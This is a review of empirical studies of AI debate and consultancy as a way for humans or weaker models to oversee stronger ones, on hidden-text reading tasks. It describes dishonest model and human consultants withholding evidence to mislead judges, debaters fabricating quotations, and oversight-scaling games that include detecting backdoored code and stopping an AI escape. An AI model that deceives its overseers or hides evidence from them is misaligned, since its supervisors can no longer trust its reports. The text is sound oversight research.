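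In the human debate, the dishonest debater had a good quotation, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans that his side favours any disturbance close to the United States. The honest debater quoted a later passage in which the police arrest the Cubans, who complain that a Russian has framed them. The judge misread the honest debater's argument and after one round was 70% in favour of the wrong answer. The judge asked how buying arms could count as being framed. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans' room, in a stolen car. The dishonest debater had no answer, and after three rounds the judge was 99% sure of the right answer.

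The human consultant defended the wrong answer for eleven rounds. The judge grew suspicious and asked what someone defending the other answer would cite. The consultant mentioned the arrest, said it would be hard to build a case on, and never quoted the passage about planting the invoice. The judge then asked for the first 500 characters of the story and later the last 500, but neither passage helped because the judge did not know where to look. The judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, noting that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

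A judge can sometimes get the evidence without an opposing debater. Another consultancy concerned *Muck Man*, a story about convicts who have their bodies altered to work on other planets. The consultant had to argue that the main benefit of the change was superhuman powers. Each quotation was marked with its position in the story, so the judge could see that the consultant had skipped text between two quotations, and asked for it. The consultant supplied most of it but left out seven words. The judge insisted on seeing them, and they were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". This helped the judge reach the right answer, that people did it for shorter prison sentences. The exchange took nine rounds, and Michael and colleagues call the outcome atypical.

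### What the opponent contributed

Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. Judges were right 74% of the time overall, so if about half of the consultants were dishonest, judges were right about 88% of the time with honest ones. A dishonest consultant could not succeed 50% of the time by refusing to answer, because the judge knew which answer the consultant was defending and would have taken silence as a sign that the story didn't support it.

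Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged the causes of the judge's error. The reported percentages are consistent with 24 debates and 25 consultancies, so each session counts for about four percentage points. A session could have several tags, and the table lists the most common tags.

| Cause | Wrong consultancies | Wrong debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | does not apply |
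| Honest expert failed to use important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest expert | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest expert appealed to the judge's false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Expert did not respond to the other side | 0% | 21% |

In about half of the failed consultancies, the judge lacked evidence the consultant had an incentive to withhold. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can supply that evidence without being asked.

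Debates failed mostly for other reasons. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater did not present useful evidence from the story when it was needed. In a third, the judge stopped too soon, either after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters could not answer the judge's latest reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations. In two, the debater defending the right answer lied. One of them invented a second woman on a balcony to explain a killing, and when the opponent pointed out the lie, the judge became 99% sure of the wrong answer.

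Michael and colleagues conclude from these causes that more skilled experts should make debate better, because honest debaters will miss less evidence, but consultancy worse, because dishonest consultants will hide evidence more successfully. The tags give only limited support for this. The researchers tagged only sessions with wrong verdicts, so we don't know how often honest debaters overlooked evidence and still won. A more skilled dishonest debater would also make better use of whatever the honest debater missed. The researchers say their conclusion needs further testing.

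The opponent may also have made a debater's unsupported claims more useful to the judge. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge can give such a claim some credit if the opponent, who has also read the story, fails to refute it. A consultant has no opponent, so they have to rely on quotations. Consultants quoted more of the story per round than a pair of debaters did (402 characters against 362), but their judges learned much less.

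In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman describes the same idea as two overlapping safeguards. The judge should refuse to settle on an answer without fully satisfactory evidence, and the opposing debater should expose whatever the judge might miss. Consultancy keeps the demanding judge but has no opposing debater. Bowman does not want to rely on the judge alone, because that would require nearly infallible human reasoning.

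An opponent in a debate both presents the case for the other answer and attacks the case already made. The 2023 experiment cannot separate these two effects, because its consultancy judges heard only one side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later added a condition called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither expert has seen the other's. Any advantage of debate over double consultancy must come from the experts' responses to each other.

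### GPT-4 was a poor liar

When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right more often with dishonest consultants (87%) than with honest ones (74%), even though the story supported the honest consultants' answers. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could often expose a dishonest GPT-4 by questioning it. Participants learned to ask for a summary of the whole story, or for the case for the other answer, and a dishonest GPT-4 would sometimes argue better for that answer than for its own. One clumsy lie was enough to convince the judge that it was dishonest. An honest consultant could not offer equally strong proof of its honesty, so the judge might remain doubtful to the end.

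GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have made it worse at deception than its other abilities would suggest. If so, the 80% accuracy for GPT-4 consultancy is weak evidence about consultancy with a model that deceives readily and well. Human consultants were much better at deception, and judges were less accurate with them.

GPT-4 was also a weak debater. It produced 127 characters of new quotation per round, about a third as much as human debaters, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges gave GPT-4 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, and people 2.5. In the GPT-4 debate about Pashkov, both sides repeatedly quoted the remark about disturbances near the United States for seven rounds, until the judge called the argument circular and ended the debate, assigning 65% probability to the right answer.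 An opponent who seldom brings new evidence or answers the other side does little that a judge could not do alone, which would explain why GPT-4's debates were no better than its consultancies.

Michael and colleagues treat the difference between GPT-4 debates and human debates as evidence that debate works better with more skilled debaters, but the two groups of debaters differed in many ways besides skill, and the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The comparison is also out of date. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments in which AI systems persuaded people more reliably than world championship debaters did, mainly by supplying more information faster. Supplying evidence was one of GPT-4's main weaknesses in 2023. However, the 2026 experiments measured persuasion in conversation, so they do not show whether an equally able opponent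 would make a judge harder to deceive.

### How firm is the difference?

The ten-point difference between groups of 154 and 96 sessions is fairly uncertain, with a rough 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. If judges had got one more human debate wrong, the p value would have risen from 0.04 to about 0.06. The test also doesn't correct for the multiple comparisons possible among four conditions, although human debate against human consultancy was the most important one.

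The team began collecting human debates in February, but developed the consultancy baseline only in June and added GPT-4 to the software in July. The participants changed over these months, and those who stayed had much more practice with debates than with consultancies. This could have biased the comparison in either direction. Judges new to consultancy might have asked poor questions, which would lower their accuracy, but inexperienced consultants might have lied badly, which would raise it.

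In an appendix, Michael and colleagues try to correct for differences between judges with a statistical model that gives each judge an overall skill level and a separate adjustment for each condition. The estimated accuracy for a typical judge is about 86% in human debates and 75% in human consultancies. The difference is still significant, but only barely (p = 0.0487). The model does not adjust for who the debaters were or how much practice participants had by a given date.

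The significance tests also assume that the sessions are independent, and they weren't. The team asked several questions about each story and sometimes held several debates on the same question. If some stories were easy and others hard, the 154 debates would provide less information than 154 independent ones. Michael and colleagues checked whether verdicts on the same story or question resembled each other more than verdicts in general. In human debates, the variance of the verdicts (coded as right or wrong) was 0.13 overall and 0.15 within stories. In human consultancies, it was 0.20 and 0.19. If the story largely determined the outcome, the variance within stories would be much lower than the overall variance. This is reassuring, but there were fewer than three debates per story on average, so the check could easily miss a moderate effect.

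Skill varied widely between judges. The two best were right in all 36 human debates they judged, which means the others were right in about 80% of theirs. Michael and colleagues see this as a sign that careful judging could raise accuracy further. The variation also means that the average depends on who judged most often. Six of the 19 participants were on the research team, and a supervisor recruiting ordinary raters might not find judges as patient or interested in the result.

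The experiment had no condition in which judges answered without help. Michael and colleagues rely instead on the judges' opening probabilities, which were nearly always close to even. The judges therefore probably did not know the answers, but people who feel they are guessing can still do somewhat better or worse than chance. The missing condition makes the share of the gap recovered less certain, though it does not affect the comparison between debate and consultancy.

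### Lies nobody thought of

The results also depend on how well the dishonest debaters played. A better liar might have found a strategy that the honest debaters could not answer, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their liars may have missed such strategies or given up too easily. In one of the five human debates that they sampled at random for publication, the dishonest debater gave up in the second round, offering no argument and asking for the judge's vote because it would make the debater happy.

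Reading the transcripts more closely would not settle the matter, because someone would have to invent a better lie and then guess whether the honest debater would have rebutted it and whether the judge would have been convinced. Michael and colleagues conclude that a proper test needs AI debaters under much stronger pressure to win. They did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but their debaters had read the whole story and could quote it as evidence, so an honest debater who suspected a false claim could usually check it against the text. In the physics debates at OpenAI, knowing that an argument contained a mistake did not help the honest debater find the mistake.

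Longer debates would not make the test much harder. Bowman points out in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that debaters keep quoting the story, so in a long enough debate the judge can read it and ignore the arguments. This would take about 55 rounds if the debaters used their full allowance of quotations. The method therefore cannot show how debate works when there is far too much relevant evidence for any judge to read, or when the judge could read all of it and still not understand it.

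In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the study's lead author, Julian Michael, still took the result as evidence that supervisors should use debate for hard tasks once models argue well enough, but he noted that the result came from a single kind of task. Carro and colleagues have since tested AI experts arguing about science and technology, with no hidden text, and found that debate improved people's answers but consultancy did not.

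## Can debates between language models help people and weaker models?

When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the experts, debate helped judges no more than consultancy did. A few months later, Khan and colleagues ran a larger experiment, also with OpenAI models and science fiction stories hidden from the judges, and found a clear advantage for debate. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. When a language model was the judge, it chose correctly 76% of the time after debates and 54% after consultancies.

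### Sixteen drafts of each argument

In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the arguments for both sides. Each debate had three rounds, and in each round the two debaters wrote at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. They were instructed to present a case in the first round, attack the opponent's case in the second, and answer the opponent's attack in the third. Debaters could write up to 150 words per argument and consultants up to 300, so no transcript was longer than 900 words. The software that verified quotations ignored punctuation and capitalization, and judges were told to trust only the quotations it marked as verified.

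To make the arguments more convincing, Khan and colleagues used best-of-16 sampling. The debater wrote 16 versions of each argument. A second copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which also had not seen the story, read each version next to a dummy reply that merely asserted the opposite, and estimated how likely the debater's answer was to be right. The version with the highest estimate went into the debate. The selecting model was not told which answer was correct, so it picked persuasive arguments for wrong answers as well as right ones.

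Both debaters received the same instructions apart from the answer they had to defend. Khan and colleagues advise against telling a debater that its answer is wrong, because models trained to be honest then tend to concede. A concession makes the judge's task trivial, so it raises accuracy without showing anything about debate. Models sometimes conceded anyway, and one small rewording of the consultant's instructions led to concessions on a further 3% of the questions. The researchers therefore chose instructions by how often the debaters won rather than by how often the judge was right.

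They measured accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model, so that neither answer had a better advocate. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses the same kind of hidden-text debate and the same measure.

### Judges selected without an answer key

Khan and colleagues hired 30 people through Pareto, a company that supplies annotators, and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, each person judged 24 easy questions about magazine articles and saw the right answer after each one. In the second week, they judged 24 hard questions about stories and did not see the answers. The researchers then kept 21 of the judges, dropping everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges and everyone whose written explanations they rated as poor.

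The experimenters kept the judges who agreed most with the others, rather than the most accurate ones, because a supervisor of a superhuman system would have no answer key for the questions that matter. When they later used the answer key to rank the judges by accuracy, the order was nearly the same, as one would expect if most judges are right most of the time. The method would fail on questions where a dishonest debater fools nearly everyone, because it would remove the few judges who noticed.

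The remaining judges spent an hour or two practising how to state probabilities, since many had wrongly concluded during training that they should always give the highest confidence. The main experiment followed five weeks of pilot tests, and the judges gave 953 verdicts in it over four weeks. It had 47 questions, each about a different story, and the judges did not learn whether they were right. The models produced a new transcript for every verdict. Some judges questioned the experts between rounds, while others read a finished transcript. In the finished consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions in the judge's place.

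### How much of the gap debate closed

| | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60% | 48% |
| After consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| After debate | 88% | 76% |
| With the story | at least 89% (estimate) | 92.5% |

The unaided model scored about as well as guessing, so it probably did not remember the stories from its training data. Debate, with an unrounded score of 75.6%, recovered (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or 62%, of the gap between the unaided model and the model with the story. Consultancy recovered about 13%. On a larger set of 400 questions, Khan and colleagues reported that debate recovered 60%.

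The share for people is much less certain, because neither baseline comes from the same questions as the debates. The lower baseline, 60%, comes from a separate test on 24 other questions. The upper baseline, 89%, is what readers in the original QuALITY study scored on hard questions. Khan and colleagues expect the true ceiling to be higher, because those readers chose among four answers instead of two, and the debates used only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly. Debate recovered 97% of the gap if the ceiling is 89%, but 70% if it is 100%.

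The advantage of debate over consultancy is better supported. For human judges, it was statistically significant when they read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and narrowly so when they asked questions (p = 0.048). With only 47 questions, a few unusual ones could still have affected the result, but the researchers had already run seven smaller batches, each with new questions. Debate beat consultancy in every batch that included both, and people's accuracy with finished debates stayed between 86% and 92%.

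The benefit of debate for *weaker* models was less clear. Dan Valentine, a co-author of the study, wrote on the AI Alignment Forum that debate helped GPT-4-Turbo greatly and Claude 2.1 only slightly, and that there was no clear signal for GPT-3.5. The debaters were also GPT-4-Turbo, so when that model judged, it lacked only access to the story. On the 400 questions, every model judge did better with debate than with consultancy, but the advantage was larger for more capable judges. People did better than any of the models. Carro and colleagues later saw a similar contrast, with mixed results when newer models judged their debates.

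### Questions from the judge

Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because questions allow a judge to steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. Model judges were less accurate when they asked questions.

One possible reason is that the opponent already raises the objections a judge would think of. A consultancy has no opponent, and longer questioning did help there. Model judges became more accurate as consultancies grew longer, up to six rounds, because consultants defending wrong answers convinced them less often. In debates, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate after the second.

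This result also bears on the 2023 human debates, in which Michael and colleagues let judges question the debaters. The earlier studies with null results had not allowed this. The judges' questions now seem unlikely to explain the difference in results, although human debaters may answer questions more usefully than GPT-4-Turbo did.

### Which verdicts to trust

The judges gave each verdict with a confidence of up to 95%. Their confidence matched their accuracy better after debates than after consultancies, and when it didn't match, they were usually too cautious. This makes it possible to discard doubtful verdicts. For finished debates, Khan and colleagues dropped every verdict given with less than 75% confidence, which left 65% of the questions. The judges had answered 94% of those correctly. Debate did better than consultancy at every threshold they set.

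About 77% of the discarded verdicts must have been right for the overall accuracy to be 88%. The filter removed roughly two thirds of the errors and left confident mistakes on about 4% of all questions. Judges in the earlier human debates were overconfident when they gave confidence levels above 90%. However, their confidence was not capped at 95%, and they may have had less practice in stating probabilities, so the difference may not be due to the debates.

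In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges' confidence was a weaker guide to whether their verdicts were correct. Keeping only verdicts with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but left just 28% of the verdicts.

Combining verdicts from several people worked better. Khan and colleagues added up the judges' confidence in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total. With six judges per question, accuracy after debates rose to between 95% and 98%. But each judge had read a different debate on the question, so this required six debates as well as six people. The researchers could not tell whether combining verdicts mainly corrected careless judging or made up for bad debates.

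### What the honest debaters missed

Human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, 161 times in all. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of these cases alongside the stories and the judges' explanations, and tagged each transcript with one or more causes. The table lists the most common causes.

| Cause | Wrong consultancies | Wrong debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 74% | does not apply |
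| Honest expert chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| Honest debater did not properly answer the opponent | does not apply | 26% |
| Quotations could not easily show the right answer | 5% | 26% |
| Judge misread or overlooked something | 11% | 25% |
| Judge believed a dishonest consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | does not apply |

Human experts had shown the same pattern in 2023, but less strongly. In one failed consultancy, the question was why nobody in a town knew a man called Haron Gorka. The consultant argued that Gorka was using a false name. The judge guessed correctly that Gorka was a visitor from another star, and asked about it twice. The consultant never quoted the line about centuries of travel between star systems, and the judge chose the false-name answer with 55% confidence.

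One failed debate was about a story in which two aliens meet in Tangier. Paul is looking for a new source of meat, and the narrator is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. The judge had to decide what Paul is doing there. The dishonest debater quoted the narrator's remark about tourists and attributed it to Paul. The honest debater objected, but quoted the same line about meat in all three rounds without the surrounding words that would have shown who was speaking. The judge chose the wrong answer, again with 55% confidence, partly because the software had correctly marked the narrator's remark as a genuine quotation.

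Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did. The tags support this for the debates that failed. The tags do not show how a dishonest debater would use the same improvement in skill, but in the researchers' other tests, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

### Why did GPT-4's earlier debates not help?

With AI consultants, human judges were about equally accurate in the two studies, at 80% in the first and 78% in the second. With AI debaters, their accuracy rose from 78% to 88%. Khan and colleagues used a newer model, selected its best outputs, wrote more detailed instructions, fixed the number of rounds and had different judges. Their pilot batches rule out some of these changes as the sole explanation for the higher debate accuracy.

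The first batch, in November 2023, used GPT-4-32k, the same model as the earlier study. The researchers did not select among its outputs or enforce word limits, and debate still beat consultancy in 567 verdicts on 32 questions. So debate can have an advantage without a newer model or best-of-N sampling, though both may have increased it. In a later batch with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 as debaters, people's accuracy after debates was lower than in any batch with GPT-4 models.

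Word limits are an unlikely cause, because Michael and colleagues also limited argument length. Khan and colleagues set no limits in their first batches, where debate might have outperformed consultancy simply because its transcripts were longer. From the sixth batch on, they gave consultants twice as many words per argument as debaters, and debate kept its advantage.

The effect of fixing the number of rounds is less clear. Michael and colleagues had found that judges sometimes ended a debate too early. Khan and colleagues fixed the number at three to prevent this, but they didn't compare this format with debates that human judges could end when they chose. Their tests with one to six rounds used model judges, which read the transcript they are given and can't end a debate early out of impatience.

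Better instructions are a plausible cause. The GPT-4 debaters in the first study repeated their quotations and rarely answered each other, and Michael and colleagues acknowledged that they might not have worked enough on the prompt. The new instructions told debaters to find their opponent's biggest flaws and to keep introducing new quotations. A private scratchpad for planning arguments also made debaters win more often. But the researchers tested these changes with a model judge. They did not compare the old and new instructions to see whether the gap between debate and consultancy changed for human judges.

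Chance may also account for some of the difference. The first study had only 87 debates and 76 consultancies with GPT-4. It found a two-point advantage for consultancy, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 14 points in favour of consultancy to 10 points in favour of debate. A real ten-point benefit from debate, like the one in the second study, is just within that interval.

The consultancy scores were similar, but the models differed in how well they lied. In the first study, judges were more accurate with dishonest GPT-4 consultants than with honest ones. Khan and colleagues found the opposite. Their judges made most of their errors with dishonest consultants, and some judges coped much better than others. Their comparison is therefore closer to the one between human experts, where a consultant could also hide evidence effectively.

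### Quotations did more than arguments

In an appendix, Khan and colleagues tested what the quotations contributed. GPT-4-Turbo judged debates and consultancies in which the experts could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. It was by far the most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because experts defending wrong answers could lie more easily.

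Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that written arguments did not help people who already had quotations from both sides, and this model judge did worse when it also saw arguments. The opponent still mattered in the version with quotations alone, because it picked the evidence for the other answer. But the result suggests that debate helped mainly by bringing out evidence from both sides, and less by letting the two sides reason with each other. The main experiment included arguments because they are natural for people to read and closer to how people would use such a system. The researchers did not repeat the test with human judges, but in a survey during the pilots, 13 of the 16 judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations.

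The judge also has to pay attention to the verification marks. At first, model judges believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones, even though their instructions explained the difference. When the researchers changed the marks in finished debates on 150 questions, accuracy stayed almost the same. After they made the instructions stricter and repeated the test, accuracy fell when they marked the honest debater's quotations as unverified and was high when they marked the dishonest debater's quotations that way.

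The 88% and 76% results depend on a text that everyone trusts and a program that can check quotations against it. Without them, as Khan and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out. They conjecture that debates in other fields will need their own kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics. Models may also know things from training that they cannot quote from any source. Even where quotations can be checked, the check only confirms that the words are in the text, not who said them, which the judge of the Tangier debate needed to know.

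### What sways a model judge

Model judges had some biases that people mostly did not share. Their verdicts could change when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers without changing the arguments. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the worst affected. To correct for this, Khan and colleagues had the model judge every debate in both orders and averaged the results. Averaging gives a fair estimate of accuracy, but it does not make a single verdict more reliable. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes gave contradictory verdicts on the same debate, with more than 98% confidence in each.

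GPT-4-Turbo also tended to favor longer arguments when debaters aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, so the main experiment had strict length limits. The researchers had noticed that some apparent improvements to the debaters also made their arguments longer, and at first could not tell whether the arguments were better.

Models released after 2023 can also be sensitive to speaking order. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, judging claims about Covid and the climate, was more consistent with debates than with consultants, whose errors it often accepted. But its accuracy after debates depended on whether the debater with the right answer spoke first.

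Some simple measures made model judges more accurate. Taking the majority of several verdicts on the same debate raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by four percentage points, and showing it a few worked examples raised it by about six. Khan and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on the human debates from the 2023 study. Training it to give only the right answer brought it to the level of Claude 2.1, but training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it worse.

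They also had a GPT-4 judge read the 2023 transcripts, in which people had argued before human judges. Valentine reports, without giving figures, that after debates the model was more accurate and agreed with the human judges much more often than after consultancies. The human debaters had no reason to look for a model's weaknesses. Valentine expects that people who knew the judge was a language model would try strange adversarial strategies, and says it would not be surprising if these worked.

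## Does a more persuasive debater make the judge more accurate?

Debate training would reward a model for each verdict it won, so a trained debater should win more often than the prompted debaters in these experiments. If more persuasive debaters make judges less accurate, training would gradually destroy the advantage debate has shown so far, but if they make judges more accurate, training would also improve the supervision that models receive. Researchers can get some idea of which is more likely without training anything, by comparing weak debaters with strong ones, so these comparisons are the prompted-model results most relevant to training.

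### Ratings for winning and for telling the truth

A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues had each pair of debaters argue every question twice, swapping answers the second time, and averaged the results. Researchers can calculate a win rate without knowing the right answers, so they could also measure it on questions that no human can answer.

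Elo ratings, which come from chess, combine win rates against different opponents into one number per debater. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win this share of their debates:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25 and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the stronger debater should win 1/(1 + 0.56), or 64%, of the debates. A 200-point lead gives 76% and a 400-point lead gives 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Khan and colleagues gave a rating of zero to Claude 2.1 without any selection among its outputs.

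They also treated each debater as two players, one defending right answers and the other defending wrong ones, and rated them separately. The difference between the two ratings is the advantage of arguing for the truth, and it predicts the judge's accuracy when a model debates a copy of itself. If a model's rating is 200 points higher when it defends the right answer, the judge should choose correctly 76% of the time.

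A debater can become more persuasive while the judge becomes less accurate. Suppose a model has a rating of 100 when it defends right answers and −100 when it defends wrong ones, and training raises these to 150 and 50. The model now wins more debates against other models, whichever answer it defends. But the gap between its two ratings has shrunk from 200 points to 100, so the judge's accuracy in debates between two copies of the model falls from 76% to 64%. Accuracy falls in this way when training raises the rating for wrong answers more than the rating for right ones.

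### A tournament of 20 debaters

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Some used the model's first attempt at each argument, and others used best-of-N sampling, with N between 4 and 32. For a few others, a critic that had read the story wrote up to 16 criticisms of a draft, another model picked the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote the draft in response. Two debaters combined best-of-N sampling with this kind of revision.

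Pairing every debater with every other would have taken 190 matches, so each debater faced only four opponents of similar strength. In each match, the two debaters argued each of 291 questions twice, swapping answers between debates, for a total of about 23,000 debates. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge.

Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 questions that were not used in the tournament. The judge was more accurate with the higher-rated debaters, and peculiarities of the tournament questions cannot explain this link. Accuracy also rose with debaters' ratings when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 judged, although these weaker judges were less accurate throughout.

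The choice of underlying model affected the ratings most. Best-of-N sampling helped more than revision, but for GPT-4-Turbo the gains stopped at about 16 samples. Within each model family, stronger debaters used more quotations that matched the story, while weaker ones more often repeated quotations or made them up. This suggests why greater skill helped debaters more when they argued for the correct answer. Getting better at finding real evidence helps a debater most when the story supports its answer.

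In the tournament, the same model judged the debates and selected the most persuasive arguments for the debaters. Best-of-N sampling therefore favoured arguments that this judge rated as persuasive, including any that exploited its errors. Accuracy still rose with the debaters' skill. When GPT-4-Base selected the arguments instead, accuracy was lower and its link with skill was weaker. GPT-4-Base had a strong bias towards one answer position, so it may simply have been worse at choosing arguments.

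There is less evidence from human judges. They were less accurate with Claude 2.1 using best-of-4 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5 using best-of-16 (−60) than with GPT-4-Turbo using best-of-16 (141). But their results with the two weaker debaters were very similar, despite the 139-point gap in ratings. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and language models differ in what persuades them. The questions also differed between these batches, and three debaters are too few to establish much of a trend.

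### More persuasive consultants

In consultancy, by contrast, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge fell as Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments for the consultants. Selection helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, which left more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers.

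Part of this decline is unavoidable. A consultant can win whether its answer is right or wrong, and if it always wins, the judge's accuracy is 50%. If a consultant wins more than half of its sessions, the judge's accuracy cannot exceed 150% minus the consultant's win rate. The maximum is therefore 80% for a win rate of 70%, and 60% for a win rate of 90%.

| | First consultant | More persuasive consultant |
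|---|---|---|
| Wins with right answers | 90% | 95% |
| Wins with wrong answers | 50% | 75% |
| Overall win rate | 70% | 85% |
| Judge's accuracy | 70% | 60% |

Debate has no such ceiling, because one debater's win is the other's loss. When two copies of a model debate, each wins half the time on average however persuasive the model is, and the judge's accuracy can be anything from 0% to 100%. This helps explain the contrast between the two trends, which matters for training. Rewarding a consultant for winning pushes the judge towards 50% accuracy, whereas rewarding a debater for winning may or may not make the judge less accurate.

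Michael and colleagues had expected both trends after studying the mistakes in their human debates and consultancies.

### A weaker trend on other tasks

Khan and colleagues' tournament used only questions about stories. Kenton and colleagues made a similar comparison across hidden-text tasks and what they call closed tasks, such as mathematics and logic questions, where the judge sees everything the debaters see. Their five debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4 sampling. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the main judge.

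All five debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer. On hidden-text tasks, this advantage seemed to grow slightly with the debater's rating, and the judge was more accurate with stronger debaters. On closed tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together, and the judge's accuracy changed little from one debater to another, with no clear trend. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges who can't see the evidence depend more on the debaters. A judge who can work out the answer alone gains less from a better debater and is perhaps also harder to mislead.

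Best-of-4 sampling raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating but did not make the judge significantly more accurate. Kenton and colleagues call this "a mildly negative sign" for debate training, because best-of-N sampling imitates some of the effects of that training. Gemini Pro 1.5 compared the four arguments with one another, whereas Khan and colleagues' selector in the story experiments rated each argument against a dummy reply. Gemini Pro 1.5 also had only four arguments to choose from, rather than 16.

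Other differences could also have hidden a trend. The ratings came from 512 pairings, far fewer than in Khan and colleagues' tournament, and each debater gave only an opening argument. Debaters could not rebut each other, so the ratings leave out one of the main ways skill is supposed to help the honest side. The randomly chosen wrong answers may also have been hard to defend, even for a skilled debater.

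The ratings may partly reflect the judge's preferences. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that models prefer arguments by models from their own family. Point differences in the two studies are not directly comparable, because Kenton and colleagues use 500 instead of 400 in the Elo formula. With 500, a 100-point lead means winning 61% of debates instead of 64%.

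### When debaters are far ahead of the judge

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied the judges as widely as the debaters. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it, and rated each model separately in each role. In debate, the judge is the overseer and wins by choosing the right answer. The researchers compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes.

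In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, more capable models were better judges, but judges were about as accurate with strong debaters as with weak ones. Engels and colleagues found similar patterns on QuALITY stories and logic problems. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, neither the judge's ability nor the debaters' made much difference.

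They consider the flat line promising because it suggests that a good judge could remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters. But in Khan and colleagues' tournament, judges became more accurate as debaters improved. If that trend had held here, the debaters' rating in this scheme would have fallen. It is hard to say how much this disagreement means, because each dataset contributed only 20 questions.

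Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to predict how often oversight would succeed when the overseen system is 400 Arena points more capable than the first overseer. Oversight could take several stages, with a trusted model overseeing a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each have a 90% chance of success would all succeed 73% of the time. The table gives the predictions for the best number of stages.

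| Game | The overseer's task | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect hidden sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The predicted success rate for debate is only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing. Debate seems to do far better than the other three games because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random players almost never win the others. The prediction also extrapolates beyond the study's data, since its strongest and weakest models were only 274 Arena points apart. The result is a reason to doubt that a flat debater rating makes debate safe at large gaps, but 20 questions per dataset are too few for a precise forecast.

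### Arguing for what a model believes

These studies call a debater dishonest if it defends the wrong answer, even if it believes that answer. A debater that believes its wrong answer isn't lying, and it may argue as well as an opponent who is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, therefore measured the models' beliefs before the debates.

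The researchers asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions. One dilemma was whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have. They repeated and reworded the questions, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

All four models had higher ratings when they defended what they believed, and consultants also won more often when they argued for positions they believed. Carro and colleagues take this to support the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model wrote for and against that model's belief, it rated the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

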